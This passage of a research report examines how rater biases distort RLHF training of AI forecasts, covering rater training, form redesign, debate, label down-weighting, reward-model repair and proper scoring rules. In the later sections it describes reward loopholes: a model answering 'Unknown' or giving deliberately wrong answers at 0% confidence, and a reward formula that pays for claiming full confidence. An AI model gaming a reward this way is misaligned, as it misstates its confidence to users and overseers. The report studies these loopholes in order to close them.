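| 20% | 6 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Extremising has no effect in the tram example. Under-reaction happened to leave this rater's belief at 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

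A developer should average the raters' perceived strengths before inverting the curve, because the power law describes an average. If half the raters perceive a strength of 0.6 and half perceive 2.6, inverting the average of 1.6 gives 90%. Inverting each strength separately and then averaging the results gives about 92%.

The larger danger is using the wrong values of k and β. The estimates from unequal decks of cards would "correct" 83% up to 96%, and the basketball estimates would raise it to near certainty. A team would therefore have to estimate both values from its own raters' judgments on the kind of task it wants to correct.

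For this, the team would need each rater's probability before and after reading the evidence, along with the evidence's true likelihood ratio. Ordinary preference data contain neither the probabilities nor the ratios. The evidence should range from almost worthless to very strong, and the starting beliefs should vary so that the team can separate base-rate neglect from misjudged evidence. As a guide to scale, Study 1a collected about 4,000 answers to questions with mirror-image decks, roughly 250 for each of 16 signal strengths, and obtained standard errors of 0.02 for k and 0.03 for β.

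Real forecasting questions rarely have a known likelihood ratio, but a team could group resolved questions by the probability raters gave and count how often the events happened. When the evidence is strong, about 75 questions would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 90% from the stated 83% (a difference of two standard errors). When the evidence is weak, distinguishing a true rate of 54.5% from a stated 56% would take about 4,400. Constructed questions, in which the team sets the odds itself, are therefore a more practical way to measure over-reaction to weak evidence, though raters may treat them as mathematics problems.

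### Choosing raters and keeping votes

A developer could give more weight to raters with good records instead of correcting everyone. The best evidence for this comes from forecasting tournaments. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein's (2023) review of ways to identify skilled forecasters, the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how organisers collect or combine their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a large research tournament, selected its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of participants after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions each.

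Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 90% about events that happen 90% of the time. The second has a better expected Brier score by only 0.01, and it would take about 144 independent questions for that advantage to reach two standard errors. If forecasters answer different questions, their scores also need to be adjusted for difficulty, or those with easy questions will look skilled.

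One measure that doesn't require outcomes scores each forecast by its distance from the crowd's average. This can work well when individual error is the main problem, but it rewards the wrong people when the crowd shares a bias. If the crowd's average is 83% and the evidence justifies 90%, a rater who says 90% scores worse than one who says 83%. Atanasov and Himmelstein also discuss signs of skill such as numeracy and how often people revise their forecasts, but these predict accuracy less well than past accuracy does. All these measures concern making forecasts, and a good forecaster might still favour confident wording when grading someone else's answers. Weighting raters also can't remove an error that they all make.

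Keeping every vote is simpler and avoids the distortion that majority labels introduce. Suppose 25 independent raters each have a 60% chance of preferring the bolder answer. If a developer keeps only the majority choice, the bolder answer wins 85% of the time in the reward model's training data. The fitted reward gap rises from 0.405 to 1.71, and with λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the bolder answer by about 25 million instead of 58. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual raters' views could outperform models trained on majority labels, at least on subjective tasks.

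A full record of votes also shows which comparisons divided the raters, so the developer can collect more evidence on those or give them less weight. Keeping every vote does not remove the bias the raters share, because a reward model fitted to all the votes still gives the bolder answer an undeserved advantage of 0.405.

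## Can raters be trained, or the task redesigned?

Adding raters or keeping a full record of their votes doesn't remove a bias they share, so a developer might try to train the raters or redesign the task. The best evidence on training comes from volunteers who made forecasts rather than graded them. One group of researchers has trained preference raters directly, but on a simple driving game. Most of the evidence on redesign comes from online participants who judged whether claims were true.

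### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project asked volunteers for probabilities on 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four seasons between 2011 and 2015 in which the project gave randomly selected volunteers training that took no more than an hour.

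The training taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar cases with a known base rate. It also covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models, revising a forecast by as much as the new evidence warrants, and recognising common biases. Later versions added quizzes and a section on politics. Chang and colleagues illustrate the first lesson with Iraq in 2003. About 13% of all countries, and 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but policymakers took the intelligence agencies' estimate to mean that Iraq almost certainly had them. Starting from a base rate of 17%, they would have needed strong additional evidence to be that confident.

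Trained forecasters had better Brier scores every season (on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2):

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A separate first-season course on imagining best and worst cases did about as well, with an 11% improvement. The trained groups kept their lead throughout each season, which lasted about nine months. Untrained people who returned for a second season scored no better than untrained newcomers.

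These figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions in a season. If the training led weaker forecasters to quit, it would look more effective than it was. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and motivated, so paid raters might learn less from the same hour of training.

It isn't clear which lesson helped. In the fourth season, trained forecasters marked the principles they had used for each forecast, and those who cited comparison classes had the best scores. But that may be because questions with an obvious comparison class are easier.

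### Why good forecasters take small steps

Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts in smaller, more frequent steps, according to an article in Scientific American. In *Small steps to accuracy*, a study of 515 forecasters and 481 questions, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found the same habit among the most accurate forecasters. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed the estimate by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points.

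People who took small steps had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their success doesn't show that raters should move less. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger and smaller steps, and found that making each step 20% to 30% larger would have improved final scores by 0.3%, so these forecasters, if anything, moved slightly too little. A rater who starts at 20% and learns of the committee's endorsement should move 40 points at once, and a rule to take small steps would prevent that.

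### Training people or choosing them

Forecasting skill lasts, so selecting skilled forecasters as raters is an alternative to training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events, reports that skill was surprisingly consistent over two years. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, forecasters' scores on one half of their questions correlated at 0.75 with their scores on the other half.

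Given that figure, and if scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters on one set of questions should score roughly 1.8 standard deviations better than average on the next, and the top half about 0.6 better. In Chang and colleagues' data, training improved scores by between 0.3 and 0.6. Strict selection therefore gains much more than an hour of training, but it discards nearly everyone and requires many questions with known outcomes. A developer could also use both selection and training.

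Good forecasters also seem to do well on problems other than forecasting. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave laboratory tasks to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates in two surveys, the first with 340 people. One problem tested for base-rate neglect with a positive mammogram that implied only about an 8% chance of breast cancer. Superforecasters matched or beat the other groups at making judgments that were consistent and obeyed the rules of probability.

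This isn't evidence that training carries over to new tasks, because the project chose the superforecasters for their accuracy and put them in elite teams, while the ordinary forecasters worked alone without training. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest using good forecasters for other analytical work, but the evidence they review is also correlational.

### Does training remove the errors that raters share?

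Averaging across raters already removes much of the error that varies from one rater to another, so training is most valuable if it reduces the errors they share. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament data to separate three ways of improving a forecast. Forecasters can stop giving probabilities that are too high or too low overall (bias), find more relevant evidence (information), or vary less in ways unrelated to what happens (noise). Training, teamwork and selection each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training aimed to correct biases.

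At first, this makes training look like an expensive substitute for adding raters, because the same researchers found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

But their "noise" includes some errors that averaging can't remove. Suppose a forecaster says 90% whenever the evidence justifies 70%, and 10% whenever it justifies 30%. If the two cases are equally common, the forecasts are right on average, so the model's estimate of bias is zero and part of the overreaction is counted as noise. A hundred raters with the same habit would still average 90% and 10%. Chang and colleagues note that training reduced overconfidence, so some of the measured drop in noise may reflect less shared overreaction.

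### From making forecasts to judging them

Unlike forecasters, who produce their own number and later find out how well it scored, raters judge someone else's number, along with its wording and reasons, and may never learn the outcome. Training in comparison classes should help with part of this job, since ignoring the base rate is enough to make a rater pick the wrong tram answer. The training didn't cover a liking for confident wording, or grading other people's forecasts after the result is known. In Yeung's experiments, many people who understood that two forecasts were equivalent still rated them differently.

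No published study seems to have trained people to forecast and then tested how well they judge other people's forecasts. One of Mellers and colleagues' tasks comes closest. Participants imagined reading an intelligence report with statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal", and gave the number they thought each phrase meant, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. The researchers checked whether participants interpreted a phrase the same way from one event to another. A rater with this skill would be less likely to read "probably" as 80% in one answer and 55% in the next. But understanding a forecast is only the first step in judging it, and the study again compared selected groups.

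A developer could test this directly and cheaply by giving half its raters the hour of training, then asking all of them to compare pairs of old forecasts without telling them what happened. Scoring the chosen forecasts against the actual outcomes over many questions would show whether the trained raters picked better ones.

### Instructing preference raters

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to give preferences. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal, then compared pairs of short clips. A person can judge a clip by the points the vehicle scores in it or by how good its decisions are. These can conflict, since a vehicle may pick up coins while driving away from its goal.

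Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used examples and practice to teach one group to calculate points and another to calculate the quality of decisions, and left a third group untrained. Each group had ten people. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the method they were taught. In a new game with different rules, the points training still had this effect, but the decisions training did not. The researchers suspect that the quality of decisions was too tiring to calculate. The untrained group also already judged largely by decisions, which left less room for improvement.

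Raters who followed a method more closely didn't always produce better training data. Those trained to count points made choices that matched that method well, but the reward model trained on those choices did comparatively poorly.

The researchers also tried changing only the question, with nine or ten people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference.

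One version of the game was more like forecasting because tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. Again, asking about decision-making had no significant effect, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real one. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it made people judge more by decisions. A developer who hopes to correct outcome bias by rewording a question should therefore test the new wording first.

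### Changing the task

Several changes to the rating task target particular errors:

| Change | Error it targets | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the rater's own probability first | Judging the wording instead of the forecast | Nobody directly, though studies of other people include this step |
| Hide the outcome | Outcome bias | Only a proposal for raters |
| Ask separately whether the forecast was reasonable and whether it came true | Outcome bias | Only a proposal for forecasts; preference raters have tried similar wording in a game |
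| State base rates and show counts as icons | Base-rate neglect | Other people |
| Score answers singly as well as in pairs | Using confidence to break ties | An AI judge |
| Allow "cannot judge" | Answers with no belief behind them | Other people, in surveys |
| Show arguments on both sides | Keeping a mistaken belief, or trusting a one-sided case | Other people |

Asking raters for their own probability shows whether their choices fit their beliefs, and asking both before and after they see the evidence provides the numbers needed to estimate k and β. But writing down a number might make people stick to it. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who often re-entered their previous forecast were less accurate, though stubbornness may not be the reason. A developer could test for this effect by asking only half the raters for a number before they see the evidence.

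Hiding the outcome works best if raters grade before the event, since they may remember or look up an old result. Once the result is public, it might help to ask raters separately how good the outcome was and how good the decision was. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision, and a developer learns more from both judgments than from either alone.

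Base rates need care because someone has to choose the comparison class. If the tram example's rate of one in five is a national figure, and this council approves half of its proposals, the same endorsement justifies a probability of 86% instead of 60%, and "almost certainly" becomes the closer answer. Whoever writes the form could therefore decide which answer wins, so the form should give the source of its figures. In Anderson and colleagues' study, icons helped participants recognise sound reasoning, but the outcome still influenced them, which is a reason to hide the outcome as well.

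Scoring each answer separately would show when a preference depends on the format. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a long-known pattern in which people choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher score. Datta and Baitalik's AI judge favoured direct wording only when it compared two answers. Separate scoring doesn't fully remove the bias in people, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated the quality of one answer at a time and still marked down cautious ones.

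A "cannot judge" option gives raters an alternative to inventing a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered their raters "can't tell" and discarded those responses, which can make a shared bias look stronger. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a view and favour the bolder of two equally good answers 36 to 24, while the other 40 have no view. If everyone must choose and the 40 split evenly, the bolder answer wins 56% of the votes, a reward gap of 0.24. If the developer drops the 40, it wins 60% of the remaining votes, and the gap rises to 0.41. Counting each "cannot judge" as half a vote for each answer brings the gap back to 0.24.

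### Hearing both sides

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Two research groups have tested debate with people whose beliefs they recorded beforehand. Both compared it with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

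| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The single adviser was most harmful when it was wrong and the judge was initially right. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. An ordinary AI answer is much like this adviser because it usually presents one case. A rater comparing two answers that agree on the direction sees the same case twice.

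Rahman and colleagues' judges also had more sensible confidence after a debate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Both belief groups became more accurate after a debate, but the sceptics also improved with the single adviser, and their results did not differ significantly between the two methods.

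Some of the larger gain in Carro and colleagues' study could come from judges giving up a mistaken belief and guessing, since they began below 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Another group in the study reached 63% after reading the debates, which is more convincing. Discussing the question afterwards did not raise that figure, but weighting each judge's vote by confidence brought groups to 65%.

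All these claims were true or false, so one debater was always defending the truth. If the council's chance of approving the line is really 60%, neither "it will" nor "it won't" is the right answer. In a debate about a forecast, one side could argue that the stated probability is too high and the other that it is too low. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters. The two sides would often cite the same reports, so the form should help raters avoid counting the evidence twice.

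### A form for one forecast

The form below combines these changes for the answer that says "almost certainly". Its counts match the earlier tram example and justify a forecast of 60%, though real questions rarely come with such complete figures. A rater would complete steps 1 and 2 once, then repeat steps 3 to 6 for the second answer before choosing between them. This takes far longer than a single click (Rahman and colleagues' tasks took about 11 minutes each), so a developer might use the full form on only a sample of comparisons.

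*Will the city council approve the new tram line this year?*

1. Of 100 similar proposals in national records, 20 won approval within a year (■) and 80 did not (□).

   ```
   ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■
   □□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
   □□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
   □□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
   □□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
   ```

   What chance would you give this proposal? ____% ☐ Cannot judge

2. A committee endorsed the line in March. Both arguments below use the same records, so count them as one piece of evidence.
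   - For a higher chance: committees endorsed 12 of the 20 proposals that passed, but only 8 of the 80 that failed.
   - For a lower chance: of the 20 proposals that committees endorsed, 8 still failed.

   What chance would you give it now? ____% ☐ Cannot judge

3. Read the AI's answer: "The council will almost certainly approve the line, because a committee endorsed it in March." What probability do you think the AI is giving? ____%

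4. Given what anyone could have known when the AI answered, that probability is:
   ☐ much too low ☐ slightly too low ☐ about right ☐ slightly too high ☐ much too high ☐ Cannot judge

5. Does the answer contain any evidence that you had not already seen in step 2? ☐ No ☐ Yes: ____________

6. Leaving the probability aside, how clear is the answer? (1 = very unclear, 5 = very clear) ____

7. *For staff to complete after the deadline, without changing anything above:* Did the council approve the line? ☐ Yes ☐ No

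## Should training correct for the rater, or score forecasts without one?

Training raters and redesigning their task don't remove all the errors that raters share, so a developer still has to decide what to do with imperfect preference data. One approach keeps the rater and corrects for the errors, either in the labels or in the reward model. The other bypasses the rater where possible and rewards the AI for stating probabilities that match what happens. The evidence comes from simulated labels, tests of reward models, training on factual questions and forecasting tournaments, but none of it comes from paid raters comparing forecasts.

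### Giving suspect labels less weight

Instead of fixing the rationality parameter, c, at one value, Horter and colleagues let it vary from label to label. An AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each label then gets its own value:

c = logistic(k(θ − D))

θ is the value of D at which c falls to one half, and k controls how sharply c falls. In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so c is 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6. This is close to discarding any label the judge rates as probably biased.

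D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. Even when a question can lead people to neglect base rates, a rater who takes them into account gives a useful label. When Horter and colleagues set c based on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to expose biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, including base-rate neglect and overconfidence, and CogBias has about 29,000 on 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. Instead of using human raters, they simulated the preferences, usually by marking the biased answer as the winner in three out of four labels. They trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to train a small language model. Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer to 42.4% of the CogBias questions.

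| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers after training, c fixed at 1 | Correct answers after training, c adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased labels to one, the figures were about 10% and 49%, but only 21 questions were left for testing.

The gains depended on how well the judge identified the biased answer, which it did in 82% of CogBias pairs. Adjusting c raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the cases where the judge's verdicts were the wrong way round.

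When there are only two answers, identifying the biased one also identifies the correct one. The experiment compared adjusted values of c with fixed and random ones, but not with training directly on the judge's verdicts, so it can't show how much the simulated raters contributed.

### When most labels lean the same way

Each label's parameter c acts as its weight, so changing c can change which answer the fitted reward favours. Suppose n₁ labels with parameter c₁ favour "almost certainly" and n₂ labels with parameter c₂ favour "about 70%". The fitted reward favours "about 70%" exactly when n₂c₂ is greater than n₁c₁. If 75 labels favour "almost certainly" and 25 favour "about 70%", this requires c₁ to be less than a third of c₂.

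No set of weights can reverse a unanimous vote. Lowering the reliability c for every label doesn't correct a lopsided vote either, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the product of c and the reward gap. A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.405 when c = 1 and 0.81 when c = 0.5, so treating all raters as less reliable increases the fitted reward gap.

Suppose the judge classifies each label correctly with probability a, its errors are independent, and the developer discards every label it flags as biased. If a share b of the labels are biased, b(1 − a) biased labels and (1 − b)a sound ones survive. Sound labels then outnumber biased ones only if the judge's accuracy, a, exceeds the biased share, b. With 60 biased labels in 100, a judge with 75% accuracy leaves 15 biased labels and 30 sound ones. With 95 biased labels in 100, the same judge leaves about 24 biased labels and 4 sound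 ones.

Horter and colleagues' results roughly fit this rule, although their judge's errors were not independent. With five biased labels for every unbiased one (83% biased), the judge's accuracy was 82%, and the trained model chose the correct answer only slightly more than half the time.

Down-weighting therefore suits mistakes that some raters make some of the time, such as counting a news report twice. It works poorly for under-reaction to strong evidence or a widespread preference for confident wording. The judge may also favor confident wording, as Datta and Baitalik's AI judge did when it compared two correct answers.

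### What raters believe the AI can do

A rater's choice can also depend on how well the rater expects the AI to perform after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who assumes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the car still drives imperfectly after training, that preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

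In their simplest formal case, a safe action is worth nothing and a risky action leads to a second decision. Say the AI gains 1 point if it makes that decision well and loses 1 if it makes it badly. A perfect AI should take the risky action. For an AI that will decide badly 60% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the rater should prefer the safe one.

Dandekar and colleagues keep the logistic formula but replace the reward of each option with its value to the AI the rater imagines:

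P(A preferred to B) = logistic(c[value of A to the imagined AI − value of B to the imagined AI])

Value here means how much better an action is than what that AI would do on average in the same situation. The ideal rater has accurate beliefs about what the AI will be able to do after training. In a simplified setting, Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much mistaken beliefs can reduce performance, and in simulations the most accurate beliefs usually gave the best results. In their study with people, priming participants with different beliefs about the AI's ability significantly changed their preferences.

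The theory concerns sequences of actions, but the same reasoning could apply to forecasts. If the council has signed a contract for the tram line, "almost certainly" is justified. A rater who rewards the phrase assumes that the AI will learn to use it only when the evidence is that strong. If the AI can't tell a signed contract from an optimistic press release, it will learn to overclaim, and the rater might do better to prefer the cautious answer.

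Briefing raters on the AI's abilities is easy but may not be enough. In Kovach and colleagues' face experiment, telling people how accurate the AI was hardly changed how they used its advice.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal a bias

Correcting for a bias requires someone to decide which choices are mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't settle this, because any pattern of choices is consistent with many combinations of goals and reasoning. The same choices could come from a person who wants what they choose and reasons perfectly, or from one who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd combinations like these can be as simple as the true one.

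Suppose 60% of raters choose "almost certainly" over "about 70%". At least three explanations fit:

| What raters want | What goes wrong | Reward gap that "almost certainly" deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive answers | Nothing | +0.405 |
| Either answer equally | A bias of 0.405 towards confident wording | 0 |
| Cautious answers | A bias of 0.81 towards confident wording | −0.405 |

Collecting more choices would not favour any row of the table.

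Recording raters' beliefs narrows the possibilities. Suppose each rater states a probability, m, before choosing between forecasts of 70% and 95%, and that their choices follow this rule:

log-odds of choosing 95% = w[(m − 0.70)² − (m − 0.95)²] + t

The weight w measures how much raters care about closeness to their own belief, and t covers everything else, including tone. At m = 82.5% the two forecasts are equally close, so the bracket is zero and any preference must come from t. How choices change as m moves away from 82.5% gives w.

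If the developer also knows that the evidence justifies 60%, it can work out what raters would have chosen with that belief. The bracket is then −0.1125. With w = 10 and t = 0.405, 33% of raters would choose the 95% forecast. If the developer treats t as a bias and removes it, the figure falls to 25%. Recorded beliefs aren't enough to decide between these figures, because t could be a bias toward confident wording or a reasonable preference for plain language. Recording the prior as well would show whether a mistaken m came from the prior or from how the rater interpreted the evidence, but it wouldn't show whether t should be removed.

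Correcting for the rater may still be worth trying. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that people's irrationality can help a machine infer their goals, provided the machine models it correctly. Horter et al. and Dandekar et al. both cite this work.

### Repairing the reward model

Another option is to keep the labels as they are and correct the reward model's preference for stated confidence and unhedged wording. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, calibrated reward modelling, they added invented high and low confidence scores to both answers in each labelled pair, then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the answer labelled better and low confidence on the other.

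For one reward model, this reduced how often high confidence raised a worse answer's score, from 94% of cases to 38%. It also reduced how often high confidence raised a better answer's score, from 97% to 64%, although high confidence is appropriate there.

Their second method, calibrated reward calculation, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the AI's stated confidence, scores the rest of the answer, and then adjusts the result:

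reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without the confidence statement, the average is taken over recent answers, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer with r = 2 scores 2.8 when s is 0.9 and 1.2 when s is 0.1. An answer with r = 0 scores −0.8 when s is 0.9 and 0.8 when s is 0.1.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on two small language models and six datasets. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. When one of the models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the error was 0.26 after ordinary RLHF, 0.19 with the first method and 0.15 with the second. Accuracy rose slightly with both methods. On a test of common misconceptions, the same model's error was still 0.43 with the first method and 0.33 with the second.

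With the adjustment formula, the AI learns when to be confident but not how confident to be. For a given answer, the reward is linear in s, so the AI does best by claiming full confidence if it expects r to be above average and none if it expects r to be below. An AI with a 60% chance of beating the average by one point and a 40% chance of falling one point below it maximises its expected reward by claiming 100% confidence.

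Both methods also use existing preferences to determine which answers are good. If most raters chose an overconfident tram forecast, calibrated reward modelling would train the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on that forecast.

Fein and colleagues work inside the reward model, which converts an answer into a long list of numbers, h, before producing a score. They averaged these lists for hedged answers, then subtracted the average for the same answers worded directly. The difference, scaled to a length of one, is a "hedging" direction, p. They remove it from each new answer's list:

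h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, the removal is complete. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the average penalty for hedging is then exactly zero on the examples used to define p, though the penalty can still vary from answer to answer.

The results fit this account. All five reward models penalised hedging less after the change. They still scored direct wording higher when they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but scored hedged wording higher when they couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

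The same technique was less reliable with labels of low, medium or high confidence. Full removal raised the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, because the removed directions also held useful information. Removing half as much left the second model's correlation unchanged, so a developer would need questions with known answers to choose α.

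Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired reward models, and their questions had checkable answers. On an open forecast, a reward model without its hedging penalty could give justified and unjustified doubt the same score.

### Why a proper score makes honesty pay

Scoring probabilities against outcomes avoids having to decide which of the raters' choices were mistakes. Suppose an event has a chance q, given everything the AI knows, and the AI states p. If the reward is the log score, the expected reward is

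q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is (q − p)/(p(1 − p)). This is positive when p is too low and negative when p is too high, so the AI does best by stating q. Minus the Brier score also works as a reward, since the Brier score is proper too. With a true chance of 70%:

| Stated probability | Expected log reward | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.61 | −0.21 |
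| 95% | −0.93 | −0.27 |
| 100% | Minus infinity | −0.30 |

Training that scores forecasts without a rater uses the size of each score, so the AI receives the full penalty for a confident wrong forecast. A record of pairwise wins would not include the size of that penalty.

### Training an AI to report its confidence

The clearest tests use factual questions, whose answers a computer can check immediately. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues had a small language model answer trivia questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They rewarded the rating with a log score, capped so that a single confident mistake couldn't bring an infinite penalty.

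Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%, counting ties as half. The improvement in calibration carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but on common-sense questions it stayed at about 0.29.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also ran both of Leng and colleagues' methods on the trivia questions. The errors were 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as with no training. Training with the log score had an advantage in this comparison because it used the correct answers. Still, the results suggest how much a developer loses by relying on corrected preferences when correct answers are available.

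In this experiment, the AI's answers were fixed before the training step, and only the confidence ratings changed. This prevents an AI rewarded only for calibration from earning a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − Brier score of the stated confidence

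If an answer has a probability q of being right and the AI reports q, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q². This rises with q, so the AI does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability honestly.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks the guarantee. An honest AI with a 50% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the AI's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

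Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that came with paragraphs, and they sometimes removed the facts needed to answer.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, because a lucky guess earned the same reward as a justified answer. Asking a model trained this way to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, lowering its calibration error on the original task only to 0.34. The combined reward did much better, but calibration error on other datasets still averaged 0.21, which is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

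### Training on real events

A yes-or-no forecast is simpler in one respect, because the question names the event and the AI can't swap it for an easier one. A Brier or log reward is therefore enough by itself.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model on about 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions with known outcomes, along with news articles from before each prediction date. The best system combined seven training runs. It had a Brier score of 0.190 on newer questions, beating much larger models of the time, and made a 10% return in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket.

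The loophole returns with open-ended questions, such as who will win an election. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4% and improved both accuracy and the Brier score.

Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% beats one of 75% by only 0.0025 in expected Brier score. Detecting that advantage at two standard errors would take about 1,340 independent questions of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore recommends training on the prices of busy prediction markets, and reports that models learn better from them than from final outcomes. If those prices differed from the true probability by a random error of about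 five percentage points, 16 questions would be enough to show the same advantage.

An AI trained on market prices also learns the market's errors, including the over-reaction and under-reaction that Augenblick and colleagues found in betting prices. A developer who replaces raters with market prices to avoid these biases could therefore reintroduce them.

Training on outcomes has its own version of outcome bias. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding an AI for matching a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. The survey also notes that resolved questions may appear in an AI's training text, in which case the AI may be remembering the result.

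### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The case for bypassing raters is stronger if the AI forecasts better than they do. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the latest one is not statistically significant (p = 0.94). Professionals still took the top four individual places. The bots' result also depended on selecting the best ones, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

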